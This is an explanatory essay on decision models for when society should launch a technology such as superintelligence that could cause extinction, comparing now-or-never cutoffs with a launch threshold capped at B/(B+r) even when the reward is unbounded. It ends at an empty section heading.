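# When to launch a technology that could be catastrophic, if the reward for success has no upper limit

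## What is being decided, and what does it mean for the reward to be unbounded?

The problem of launch timing is when, if ever, a society should deploy a technology that could kill everyone. Nobody can undo the deployment. With some probability it kills everyone; otherwise it succeeds, and the people alive afterwards enjoy a reward far larger than anything they could have had without the technology. While society waits, people keep dying of disease, old age and accidents, but researchers can use the time to make the launch less dangerous.

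Most writing on this problem is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, but other technologies can raise the same problem. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could end the slow danger of warming but could also cause a disaster if the deployment went wrong. Some work in biotechnology might raise the threat from engineered diseases for a few years but permanently reduce it after that. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of how fast to scale up any risky technology. In the model, going slowly gives society time to learn how harmful the technology is and to build institutions or find technical fixes, such as vaccines, that reduce the harm.

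### Surgery or Russian roulette

In February 2026 the AI researcher Stuart Russell said that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth, which he called "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks a better comparison than roulette is a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. The operation carries a much larger risk of death that day, but if it goes well, the patient can expect many more years in better health.

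The two pictures differ because a person who puts the revolver down survives, while a heart patient who cancels the operation still has heart disease. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He uses the figure against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book contends that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. He replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

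The surgery analogy also covers timing. A patient may delay the operation in the hope of a more skilful surgeon or a safer method, but risks dying while waiting.

How well the comparison fits depends on whose interests count. The untreated condition is fatal to each person now alive, but it is not obviously fatal to humanity, which has so far replaced every generation it lost. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist in the future, for later work. On that view, the patient is the species and its illness is the background chance of extinction, which most people would put far below an individual's chance of dying in a given year. The comparison is also imperfect because a heart patient consents to the operation and risks nobody else's life, while much of Russell's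 complaint was about companies that risk everyone's.

### Where the question comes from

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies. Each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives if computers can run human minds, and over 10¹³ if people remain biological. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

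He found the matter much less one-sided for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. People alive today benefit only if they live long enough to see the new technology, so such a utilitarian must weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

In 2021 Damon Binder turned that kind of balance into a small model of when to deploy superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background hazard. The economist Charles Jones, who approached the subject from growth theory, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for very fast growth or longer lives. He published a journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom worked through the choice of a launch date in detail for people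 now alive. By November of that year the economist Li Gan was using the condition from Binder and Bostrom, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), to judge what an extra month of pause is worth to a regulator.

### The quantities in the model

These models rank options by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an operation has a 10 percent chance of killing the patient and otherwise gives them 30 more years of life, its expected value is 27 years. A launch is the irreversible deployment of the technology at a chosen date t. The catastrophe probability p is the chance that a launch on that date kills everyone, and p₀ is the chance that a launch today would. The reward C is the expected value of life after a successful launch, measured from the launch date. A launch is therefore worth (1 − p) × C at the moment it happens.

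A yearly hazard is the rate at which people die, given that they have survived so far. Bostrom sets the hazard before launch, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. After a successful launch, it drops to m₁ = 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today. Hazards add up over time, but the probability of dying is a little less than their sum because the hazard applies only to people who are still alive. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

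Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a future good counts for less merely because it is later. At 3 percent, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year today. Bostrom keeps ρ separate from mortality so that the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy a later benefit is not counted twice. Both reduce the value of a future reward, and in the basic model their sum is the cost-of-waiting rate, B = m₀ + ρ, which is 5.5 percent a year with these figures.

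Safety progress, by contrast, is a reason to delay. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk and that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The risk would be 18 percent after one year and about 7 percent after ten. The continuous rate of safety progress is then r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Because the fall is proportional, the absolute reduction shrinks over time, from two percentage points in the first year to less than one in the tenth. Nobody has measured how productive AI safety research is, as Gan points out, so any value of r is a judgement.

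Risks can also be divided into state risks and transition risks, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk, also known as step risk, comes from leaving that condition for a new one, and it generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. In the launch problem, p is the transition risk, and the hazard people face until launch is the state risk.

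In Gan's model, a single technology can pose both kinds of danger. An AI system already in use can do harm in every month of its use, and each advance to a stronger system carries its own danger. Pausing development removes the danger of advancing while the pause lasts, but the systems already running can still do harm. People who wait may therefore face harm from AI as well as the familiar disease and old age.

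### What the model leaves out

Treating the launch as a single event is a simplification. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may instead arrive through a long series of advances and deployments. He expects the same trade-offs to hold in that case, which seems reasonable as long as some of the steps are irreversible.

There are also only two possible outcomes: either everyone dies, or everyone survives and receives the reward. This leaves out outcomes such as survival under a permanent tyranny. For disasters that kill only some people, Bostrom suggests reading p as the expected fraction of the population that dies. In a plain sum of expected life-years this changes nothing, because the certain death of half the population is the same expected loss as an even chance that everyone dies. But many people would not regard those as equally bad. Jones treats the two kinds of risk alike in his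 model and notes that giving extinction more weight could lower the risk worth accepting.

In a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended that readers not fixate on the specific figures or the formal apparatus.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

In mathematical models of launch timing, an unbounded reward is usually a finite reward that is made larger and larger. Because the reward is finite at every step, expected value works as usual, and one can check whether the best decision approaches a limit as the reward grows. Bostrom speaks of "an infinite prize", but the quality of life after launch is always finite in his calculation. He lets it increase without limit and finds the value that the acceptable risk approaches.

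For anyone who is at all impatient, the reward can be unbounded only if quality of life grows without limit. With a pure time preference (ρ) of 3 percent, a life that never ended would be worth 1/0.03, or about 33 years at present quality, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is already worth 32.6. Longer life alone makes the reward unbounded only if ρ is zero.

If the reward is literally infinite, expected value no longer distinguishes a careful launch from a reckless one. Nine tenths of infinity is infinity, and so is one hundredth of it, so a launch with a 10 percent risk has the same expected value as one with a 99 percent risk. Delaying the launch by a century doesn't reduce it either. The literature mostly avoids this problem. In 2003 Bostrom set aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. In 2026 he listed infinite ethics among the "arcane" subjects outside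 his paper's scope, remarking that if they were included, expected lifespan might be infinite both with superintelligence and without it.

Goods can also be unlimited while their value is bounded. As a person's wealth grows without end, each further million may add so much less that their total well-being never passes some maximum. Economists call this bounded utility. In one version of Jones's model, the value of living for a year with consumption c is 7 − 1/c, where c = 1 is average consumption in the United States today. He picks the 7 to fit estimates of what a year of life is worth to Americans. Life today therefore scores 6 and life with infinite consumption scores 7, an improvement of one sixth. Jones also considers logarithmic utility, which rises slowly but has no maximum, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility. Whether unlimited consumption is a modest reward or an unbounded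 one therefore depends on the shape of the utility function, which nobody has observed at anywhere near the relevant levels of consumption.

In 2003, Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically greater well-being than many people with much less money. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom thought it was not at all clear that the value of further gains in either must fall sharply above some level.

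### Now or never, or a choice of date

How much the size of the reward matters depends on what the decision-maker can do instead of launching. In a now-or-never choice, the only alternative is to live without the technology for good. Bostrom's opening model assumes such a choice, and in it an immediate launch raises life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below about 97 percent. Jones also assumes that society either adopts the AI or does without it when he calculates how large a one-time risk it should accept. He acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be better to delay until the risk falls, and that calculations like his apply once it can fall no further.

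When the launch date is also a choice, the options include every later launch. The heart patient now compares surgery today with surgery next spring, perhaps under a better surgeon, and with no surgery at all. A larger reward makes both operations more attractive, so the option to wait can limit the acceptable risk even when the reward has no upper limit. Launching today must still be better than never launching, as in the now-or-never choice, but it must also be better than launching at any later date.

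## If the choice is now or never, can a large enough reward justify any risk?

Let V be the value of life without the technology, C the value of life if a launch succeeds, and p the probability of catastrophe. Launching has an expected value of (1 − p) × C, so if the choice is now or never, launching is better whenever p is below 1 − V/C. A launch is therefore worth a risk of up to 50 percent if success would double the value of life, and up to 90 percent if success would make life ten times as valuable.

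The cutoff therefore approaches 100 percent if C can grow without limit relative to V, and stops short of 100 percent if it can't. The models below all have this form, but their results differ greatly because they fill in V and C differently.

### When the reward is years of life

Bostrom measures both values in expected years of remaining life. People have 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, so launching at risk p raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40. That holds for any p below about 97 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, a launch still offers 140 expected years, more than three times what people have without it.

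He regards these figures as conservative. At the low death rate behind the 1,400-year figure, most deaths have external causes such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too. The 40-year figure is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30).

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life. At a constant yearly hazard m, life expectancy is 1/m. If each year has quality q, the value of a life is q/m. With q₀ and m₀ for life before launch and q₁ and m₁ for life after it, launching is better when

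(1 − p) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, which means p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The fraction on the right shrinks towards zero as life after launch gets better (q₁ rises) or longer (m₁ falls), so the cutoff approaches 100 percent. With 1,400 years, making life twice as good raises the cutoff only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. Quality matters more when the gain in years is modest. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to treat. The cutoff is then 33 percent if life is no better, 67 percent if it is twice as good and 93 percent if it is ten times as good.

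In these figures, a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. Bostrom's condition leaves out pure time preference, but one can add it by replacing each hazard m with m + ρ, where ρ is the annual discount rate. At 3 percent, the 40 years shrink to a present value of 18.2 years and the 1,400 years to 32.6, and the cutoff falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Much of the 97 percent therefore depends on counting centuries of extra life at full value. Even with this discounting, the cutoff would rise to 94 percent if life after launch were ten times as good.

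Many people will find it hard to accept a 97 percent chance of death for any prize. A separate objection is that the same calculation would approve a launch certain to kill 97 percent of the population. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas call a theory of value reckless if, for any sure payoff and any tiny probability, some finite prize makes the gamble better than the sure payoff. In their example, a reckless theory prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast but finite lifespan to 100 more years of life for certain. Anyone who ranks options by expected years of life has to agree once that lifespan exceeds 100 trillion years.

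Putting a limit on value avoids recklessness but leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. A timid theory allows people to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a small increase in risk. The only way to avoid both recklessness and timidity is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

### When the reward is wealth

Jones analyzes a now-or-never choice in which the main reward is consumption. His results depend heavily on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

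Utility has an upper limit if γ is above 1, and no limit if γ is 1 or below. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so enough doublings will take utility past any level. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1.

To compare these gains with the loss of life, Jones needs a value for being alive. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth around $250,000 to them, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. He therefore sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption. When γ is 2, this gives the scale from the previous section, 7 − 1/c, on which a year scores 6 today and 7 with infinite consumption.

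Jones then asks what risk would be worth taking for a "singularity", meaning infinite consumption starting at once. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. He discounts the future by a further 1 percent a year, net of the birth rate, so the total discount is 2 percent. Infinite consumption scores 7 every year from now on, which is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Life without the AI is worth 325, or 25 less, because consumption starts at today's level and takes time to grow. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent. When γ is 3, the same calculation gives 2.6 percent.

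These cutoffs are low partly because ordinary growth would take people some of the way to the maximum anyway. If consumption stayed at today's level forever without the AI, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 14.3 percent, twice as high. Growth of 2 percent provides half of the available gain without any risk of extinction.

Jones's cutoffs for two sizes of consumption gain, with and without a halving of the death rate, are as follows.

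| Risk aversion γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ of 1 or less, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, so any chance of survival, however slim, is enough to justify the risk. In the row for 1.01, utility is bounded, but its maximum on Jones's scale is 106, compared with 6 today, so the bound hardly limits the acceptable risk. In practice, the acceptable risk depends on how much better than the present the best possible life could be.

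Jones finds the 100 percent result unappealing and notes that much of economics focuses on γ above 1. It seems reasonable to reject a utility function because it justifies accepting near-certain extinction. But someone who chooses γ for that reason can't then cite the low cutoffs as independent evidence for caution.

Unbounded utility does not always lead to extreme gambles, either. In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how long to run an AI that adds 10 percent to consumption for each year of use, at a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 at a total risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not start in any of these cases, because a 2 percent chance of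 losing something worth six years' consumption is equivalent to losing 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain. Even with logarithmic utility, society eventually stops, because each further gain brings further risk and a richer population has more to lose. A single launch with an infinite reward and one fixed risk has no such stopping point.

### When no sum of money is enough

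Decision analysts met the same limit decades ago, when they tried to put a price on small chances of death. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, needed such prices to compare the harm done by different errors in a program for diagnosing lymph-node disease. He describes how early attempts went wrong by raising the price in proportion to the risk. By that rule, someone willing to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would also agree to be killed for $10 million.

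Heckerman used a 1980 model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard that avoids this conclusion. For risks below about one in 1,000, the price is roughly proportional to the risk. Above that, it rises much faster, and beyond some maximum probability of death no amount of money is enough. Howard's result assumes that the person is not suicidal and does not care how the money would affect other people after their death. Heckerman reports that most people find the result intuitive.

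Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, explains that the framework in Jones-Lee's (1974) *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury* gives a person one utility of wealth if alive and another if dead. The second covers what they can leave to their dependants. Suppose that wealth has zero utility if the person is dead. They will then accept a risk p of death in return for a payment if (1 − p) times the utility of being richer is at least the utility of their present life. If utility has a maximum, no payment can compensate for a risk above 1 − (present utility)/(maximum utility), which is the same formula as the launch cutoff.

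One can see how the price behaves by applying Jones's utility scale to a person whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's average for life. With γ at 2:

- a 1 percent risk of immediate death requires 6.5 percent more consumption
- a 10 percent risk requires three times as much
- a 14 percent risk requires 43 times as much
- a risk of one in seven or more is not worth taking for any amount

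With logarithmic utility, a large enough increase in consumption can justify any risk short of certain catastrophe, but the increase required soon becomes too large to be meaningful. A 50 percent risk requires about 400 times today's consumption, and a 90 percent risk requires about 3 × 10²³ times. So even if the utility of wealth is unbounded, there may be no actual amount of wealth that could justify a very high risk. If added years of life count at full value, a tenfold increase in life expectancy is enough to justify a 90 percent risk, and Bostrom assumes a 35-fold increase.

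The limit also depends on how much a person has to lose. Linnerooth points out that in models of this kind, the amount people will pay to improve their chance of survival rises without limit as death approaches certainty. If expected years are what matter, a heart patient who has six months to live and could have ten years after an operation should accept a risk of up to 95 percent. The cutoff is high even though the reward is finite, because the patient has so little time left without the operation. Bostrom's cutoff is high for the same reason, since a normal human lifespan is very short compared with 1,400 years.

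### Why longer life counts for so much more

When Jones assumes that the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff for infinite consumption rises from 7.1 to 30.4 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 26.9 percent at γ = 3. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years therefore raises the cutoff far more than making everyone infinitely rich does.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In his model, the value of a life is roughly the utility of each year multiplied by the number of years, after discounting. Wealth can only raise the utility of a year, which is already close to its maximum. A lower death rate increases the number of years, and extinction risk reduces it. In his example, if nobody discounts the future and success would double everyone's lifespan, a 50 percent risk of extinction exactly cancels the gain.

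Discounting lowers the risk that a longer life can justify. In Jones's main calculation, halving mortality cuts the total discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises the discounted length of life from 50 years to 66.7. A 25 percent risk cancels that gain. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion (γ), so the cutoffs at γ = 2 and γ = 3 are close together. Extra consumption accounts for the few percentage points by which they exceed 25 percent.

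Longer life still can't justify every risk in this model. Jones doesn't report the most favourable case, in which success brings infinite consumption and ends death altogether, but his formula covers it. With γ at 2, the reward would be 7/0.01 = 700, compared with 325 without the AI, and the cutoff would be 54 percent. No outcome in Jones's baseline could justify a higher risk. The bound on utility limits what a year can be worth, and the discount rate limits how many years count. If either limit is removed, the reward can grow without end. Jones's cutoffs for a longer-lived population do pass 90 percent when he discounts the future very little.

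### How close is life today to the maximum?

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much sharper divide at γ = 1. They compare a world without transformative AI (meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people), where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with a world in which such AI has taken over the main decisions. If its goals match human interests, growth accelerates. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth after a success, the highest risk worth accepting is:

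- anything short of 100 percent when γ is 0.7
- 45 percent when γ is 1
- 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5
- about 0.001 percent, or one in 87,000, when γ is 2

Faster growth matters only when γ is 1 or less. When growth after a success rises from 5 to 40 percent a year, the acceptable risk at γ = 1 rises from 9 to 53 percent, but at γ = 2 it never gets much above one in 100,000. When γ is 0.7, utility at 30 percent growth rises faster than the discount rate reduces it, so total utility is infinite and any chance of success is enough to justify the risk. If Growiec and Prettner lower the discount rate to 0.2 percent with the same γ, ordinary growth also makes total utility infinite, and they report that the two futures can't be compared.

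Jones's cutoffs at γ = 2 are far higher, at 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent even for infinite consumption. The difference comes mainly from where the two models place zero utility. Growiec and Prettner place it at subsistence, the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. At γ = 2, utility is then 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption in multiples of subsistence. With their growth and discount rates, the acceptable risk is almost exactly 0.54 divided by today's c. An acceptable risk of 0.0000115 therefore implies that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year.

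With that starting point, life is already almost perfect, so there is almost nothing left to gain. It also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones puts it at six, based on what people pay for safety. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but use Jones's value of life, the acceptable risk is 7.8 percent at γ = 2 and 16 percent at γ = 1.5. Greater risk aversion still lowers the acceptable risk, as they found, but not to the tiny numbers they reported.

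Jones's scale also has a problem at low incomes. He notes that poorer people would accept larger gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ at 2, someone with half the average American consumption should accept a 14.3 percent risk for infinite consumption, twice the cutoff for the average American. But the formula 7 − 1/c turns negative below one seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that such a life is worse than death. Billions of people live on less and plainly don't agree. Jones fitted the curve to Americans, so we can't use it to work out what risk the world as a whole should accept.

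Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, where most estimates from individual behaviour fall. They caution that their formula uses γ to describe both how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, which economists can estimate, and how much extinction risk humanity should accept for a better future, about which there is hardly any evidence. They add that the decision to deploy may fall to a few political leaders and company executives whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. The results for γ of 1 or less may predict what such people would do, even if those results are a poor guide to what everyone else would want.

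### A launch can pass the test and still be a mistake

If one grants all of Bostrom's assumptions in the now-or-never case, a launch with a 90 percent risk of killing everyone is easily justified, because it offers 140 expected years of life, compared with 40 without one. But suppose one more year of research would reduce the risk to 80 percent. A person has about a 97.5 percent chance of surviving that year, and a launch at the end of it would offer 280 expected years. Waiting is therefore worth about 274 years, almost twice as much as launching today.

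A larger reward would not make launching immediately the better choice. If life after success lasted 14,000 years, or 14 million, the value of both options would grow in the same proportion, and launching a year later would still be worth nearly twice as much as launching now.

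## Why does the option to wait put a ceiling on acceptable risk?

In an appendix to his paper, Bostrom works out how much risk is acceptable when society can also choose the launch date. If waiting steadily makes the technology safer, society should wait whenever the risk is above a certain level, however large the reward.

This example keeps his figures (m₀ = 2.5 percent, m₁ = 1/1,400 and ρ = 3 percent, so B = 5.5 percent). Launching today would carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year (r ≈ 0.105).

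### What a launch in t years is worth today

A person who expects a launch in t years can look forward to ordinary life until then. After that they get the reward, if they live long enough and the launch succeeds.

Without a launch, ordinary life would be worth A = q₀/B, where q₀ is the quality of a year of life today. With q₀ set at 1, A is 1/0.055, or 18.2 years. A launch in year t replaces ordinary life after t. The chance of being alive in year t is e^(−m₀t), and impatience reduces the value of that year by a factor of e^(−ρt). Their product is e^(−Bt), so ordinary life up to the launch is worth A(1 − e^(−Bt)).

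The reward is C = q₁/(m₁ + ρ), where q₁ is the quality of a year after a successful launch. If life becomes twice as good, C is 2/0.0307, or 65.1 years. Seen from today, it shrinks by the same e^(−Bt), and people receive it only if the launch succeeds. The chance of success in year t is 1 − p₀e^(−rt), so the whole plan is worth

E(t) = A(1 − e^(−Bt)) + C × e^(−Bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

When t is zero, this reduces to C(1 − p₀), the value of launching now, which is 32.6 years in the example. As t grows without limit, it approaches A, the value of never launching, which is 18.2 years. Waiting 6.7 years to launch has a value of 39.5 years, more than either, but a now-or-never choice excludes this option.

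### The launch threshold

To find the best date, we can ask how E(t) changes as the launch moves later. Writing p for the risk on the date in question, so that p = p₀e^(−rt), the rate of change is

E′(t) = e^(−Bt) × [(B + r) × C × p − B × (C − A)].

This is zero when the expression in square brackets is zero, and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = [B/(B + r)] × (1 − A/C).

Further delay raises the value of the plan while the risk is above p* and lowers it once the risk is below p*. Since the risk only falls over time, the single best launch date is when it reaches p*. If the risk is already at or below p* today, society should launch at once. Otherwise, it should wait (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*) years.

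The same condition can be rearranged to show what another year of waiting gains and costs:

r × p × C = B × (1 − p) × C − q₀.

The left side is the extra chance of success from a year of research, multiplied by the reward. The right side is the part of the expected reward that people lose through death and impatience, minus the year of ordinary life they enjoy while they wait. Suppose that life after launch is twice as good as it was before. At a risk of 50 percent, research adds 3.4 years of value for each year of delay. Each year of delay also loses 1.8 years of expected reward and gives back one year of ordinary life, for a net loss of 0.8 years, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the risk has fallen to 24.7 percent, the gain and the net loss are both 1.7 years, and it is time to launch.

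The threshold p* is the product of two factors. The first, 1 − A/C, is the cutoff from the now-or-never choice, where A is the value of life without the technology and C is the reward. It approaches 100 percent as C grows. The second, B/(B + r), does not contain C, so p* can't rise above B/(B + r) however large the reward becomes. This risk ceiling is 0.055/0.160 in the example, or about 34 percent.

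| Quality of life after launch | Now-or-never cutoff | Launch threshold | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 44.2% | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| 2 times as good | 72.1% | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| 10 times as good | 94.4% | 32.4% | 4.1 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 99.9% | 34.3% | 3.6 years |
| Without limit | 100% | 34.3% | 3.6 years |

The first increases in the reward raise the threshold most. Making life ten times as good takes the threshold 94 percent of the way to the ceiling, and any further increase, even to infinity, adds less than two percentage points. Bostrom calls this saturation, and remarks that his results would change little if life after launch were 1,000 or 10,000 times better than life today.

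The ceiling still allows a large gamble. A society that expects an unlimited reward and follows this rule waits 3.6 years and then launches with about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. The option to wait makes a large difference, though, because in a now-or-never choice the same society would accept any risk short of certain death.

### Would the launch date ever arrive?

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper suspected that the model would lead to endless delay. If a three-year delay is best under the model today, and next year's calculation again includes only the people then alive, another three-year delay might be best then, and the same could happen every year after.

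People who recalculate every year will keep arriving at the same launch date, as long as research keeps reducing the risk. The threshold p* stays the same because mortality, impatience and the rate of progress don't change, while the risk falls toward p*. In the example with life twice as good, the recommended wait is 6.7 years today. A year from now, the risk will be 45 percent and the recommended wait will be 5.7 years.

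Bostrom describes other ways a launch might never happen. People often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future (hyperbolic discounting). His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water, as if discounting at around 50 percent a minute. A society like that could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Even if people's preferences didn't shift in this way, those in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with decades left to wait, and each new cohort would find its own reasons to delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. In the formula, B would then change with the date or with whoever is deciding.

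### Why the size of the reward cancels out

When the reward is very large, the years of ordinary life before launch hardly matter, and the value of launching in year t is almost exactly C × e^(−Bt) × (1 − p). Doubling C doubles this value for every launch date, so a larger reward makes it more important to choose the best date but doesn't change which date is best.

The next table shows the example with an unlimited reward. Its last column is the chance of success multiplied by the share of the reward left after the delay.

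| Years waited | Chance of success | Reward left after death and discounting | Value as a share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 94.6% | 52.1% |
| 3.6 | 65.7% | 82.1% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 73.4% | 71.9% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 57.7% | 47.6% |

Any wait shorter than about 8.4 years is better than launching at once, and launching two years before or after the best date loses little. But with an unlimited reward, even a small proportional loss is an unlimited loss in years of life. The larger the reward, the more someone gives up by treating its size as a reason to hurry.

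According to Bostrom, once life after launch is attractive enough, the chance of reaching it matters most. In a simple example without discounting, if a launch today has a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, 500 of every 1,000 people now alive can expect to reach the world after launch. If society waits nine years, about 200 of the 1,000 die before launch, but the risk falls to 19 percent. Then 81 percent of the remaining 800 or so, about 645 people, can expect to reach that world. The comparison is the same whether they go on to live for a thousand years or a million.

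Even people who have studied the model can miss this. Another commenter objected that the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary, and that with a lifespan of a million or a billion years the model would recommend launching immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that his fuller models, which include discounting and diminishing returns to extra life, would not recommend immediate launch so widely even with a billion-year lifespan.

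The ceiling also holds in the simplest timing model, which has no discounting and no change in quality of life, so the reward grows without limit only because life gets longer. The threshold for launching is a risk of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is annual mortality before launch, m₁ is annual mortality after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which risk falls. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 18.6 percent for a lifespan of 1,400 years and 19.2 percent for a billion years. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the longer lifespan shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. As lifespan grows, the threshold approaches the same ceiling, B/(B + r), with B now equal to m₀ alone.

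The cancellation depends on the model's assumption about C, which is that people alive at the launch receive the same reward whenever it takes place. If the opportunity might disappear, or the reward might shrink for some reason other than death and impatience, the loss from delay would exceed B and the ceiling would be higher.

### Binder's rule

If the reward is unlimited, each year of delay shrinks its value by the proportion B but raises the chance of success. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows by a larger proportion than B each year, so society should launch when that growth has fallen to B. Binder reached the same rule in his model directly, because he assumed from the start that success matters so much that nothing before it counts. His B was the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from other causes, whereas Bostrom's is an individual's chance of dying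 plus a discount rate.

The rule gives the same ceiling as before. When the risk p falls at the rate r, the chance of success, 1 − p, rises by r × p a year. The proportional increase is therefore r × p/(1 − p). Setting this equal to B and solving for p gives B/(B + r).

In the example, the chance of success initially grows by 10.5 percent a year, almost twice the 5.5 percent lost by waiting. By the time the risk has fallen to 34.3 percent, that growth has slowed to 5.5 percent. It slows because the yearly reductions in risk get smaller, and because each percentage point adds proportionally less as the chance of success rises. Going from 50 to 55 percent is a gain of one tenth, while going from 90 to 95 percent is a gain of one eighteenth.

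*Why wait?* (2026) describes the same comparison of rates in waiting problems from psychology, economics, machine learning and the biology of life histories, where the decision depends on whether a reward is growing faster than discounting shrinks it. One of its examples is a resource that accumulates at a constant rate, with a discount rate of 5 percent. The best time to collect it is after 20 units of time, when its proportional growth has fallen to 5 percent. Anyone who finds it at time 25 should collect it immediately. The answer doesn't depend on how much of the resource accumulates per unit of time, just as the risk ceiling doesn't depend on the size of C.

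If the growth rate and the discount rate never change, an agent that starts out waiting will wait forever, as *Why wait?* points out. Safety progress alone can't cause this. The chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, so its proportional growth must eventually fall below any positive B. Endless waiting would become possible if delay also improved the reward itself indefinitely, by more than 5.5 percent a year in the example.

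Gan applies a similar test to a pause in AI development but leaves out the reward. Another month of pause is worth taking if that month's research reduces later danger by more than the danger people face while waiting. (Gan's title uses "risk ceilings" in a different sense, for limits that every plan has to satisfy.) Gan also lets the danger of waiting fall during the pause, because what researchers learn makes existing systems safer too. If those systems pose a hazard of 0.1 percent a month and learning reduces it by 5 percent a month, a 12-month pause adds a hazard of 0.9 percent, compared with 1.2 percent if nobody learned anything. In Bostrom's basic model, B is constant because AI safety research does nothing to prevent deaths from cancer or old age. Where the research also reduces the danger of waiting, B falls over time and a longer wait becomes worthwhile.

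### How the speed of progress changes the ceiling

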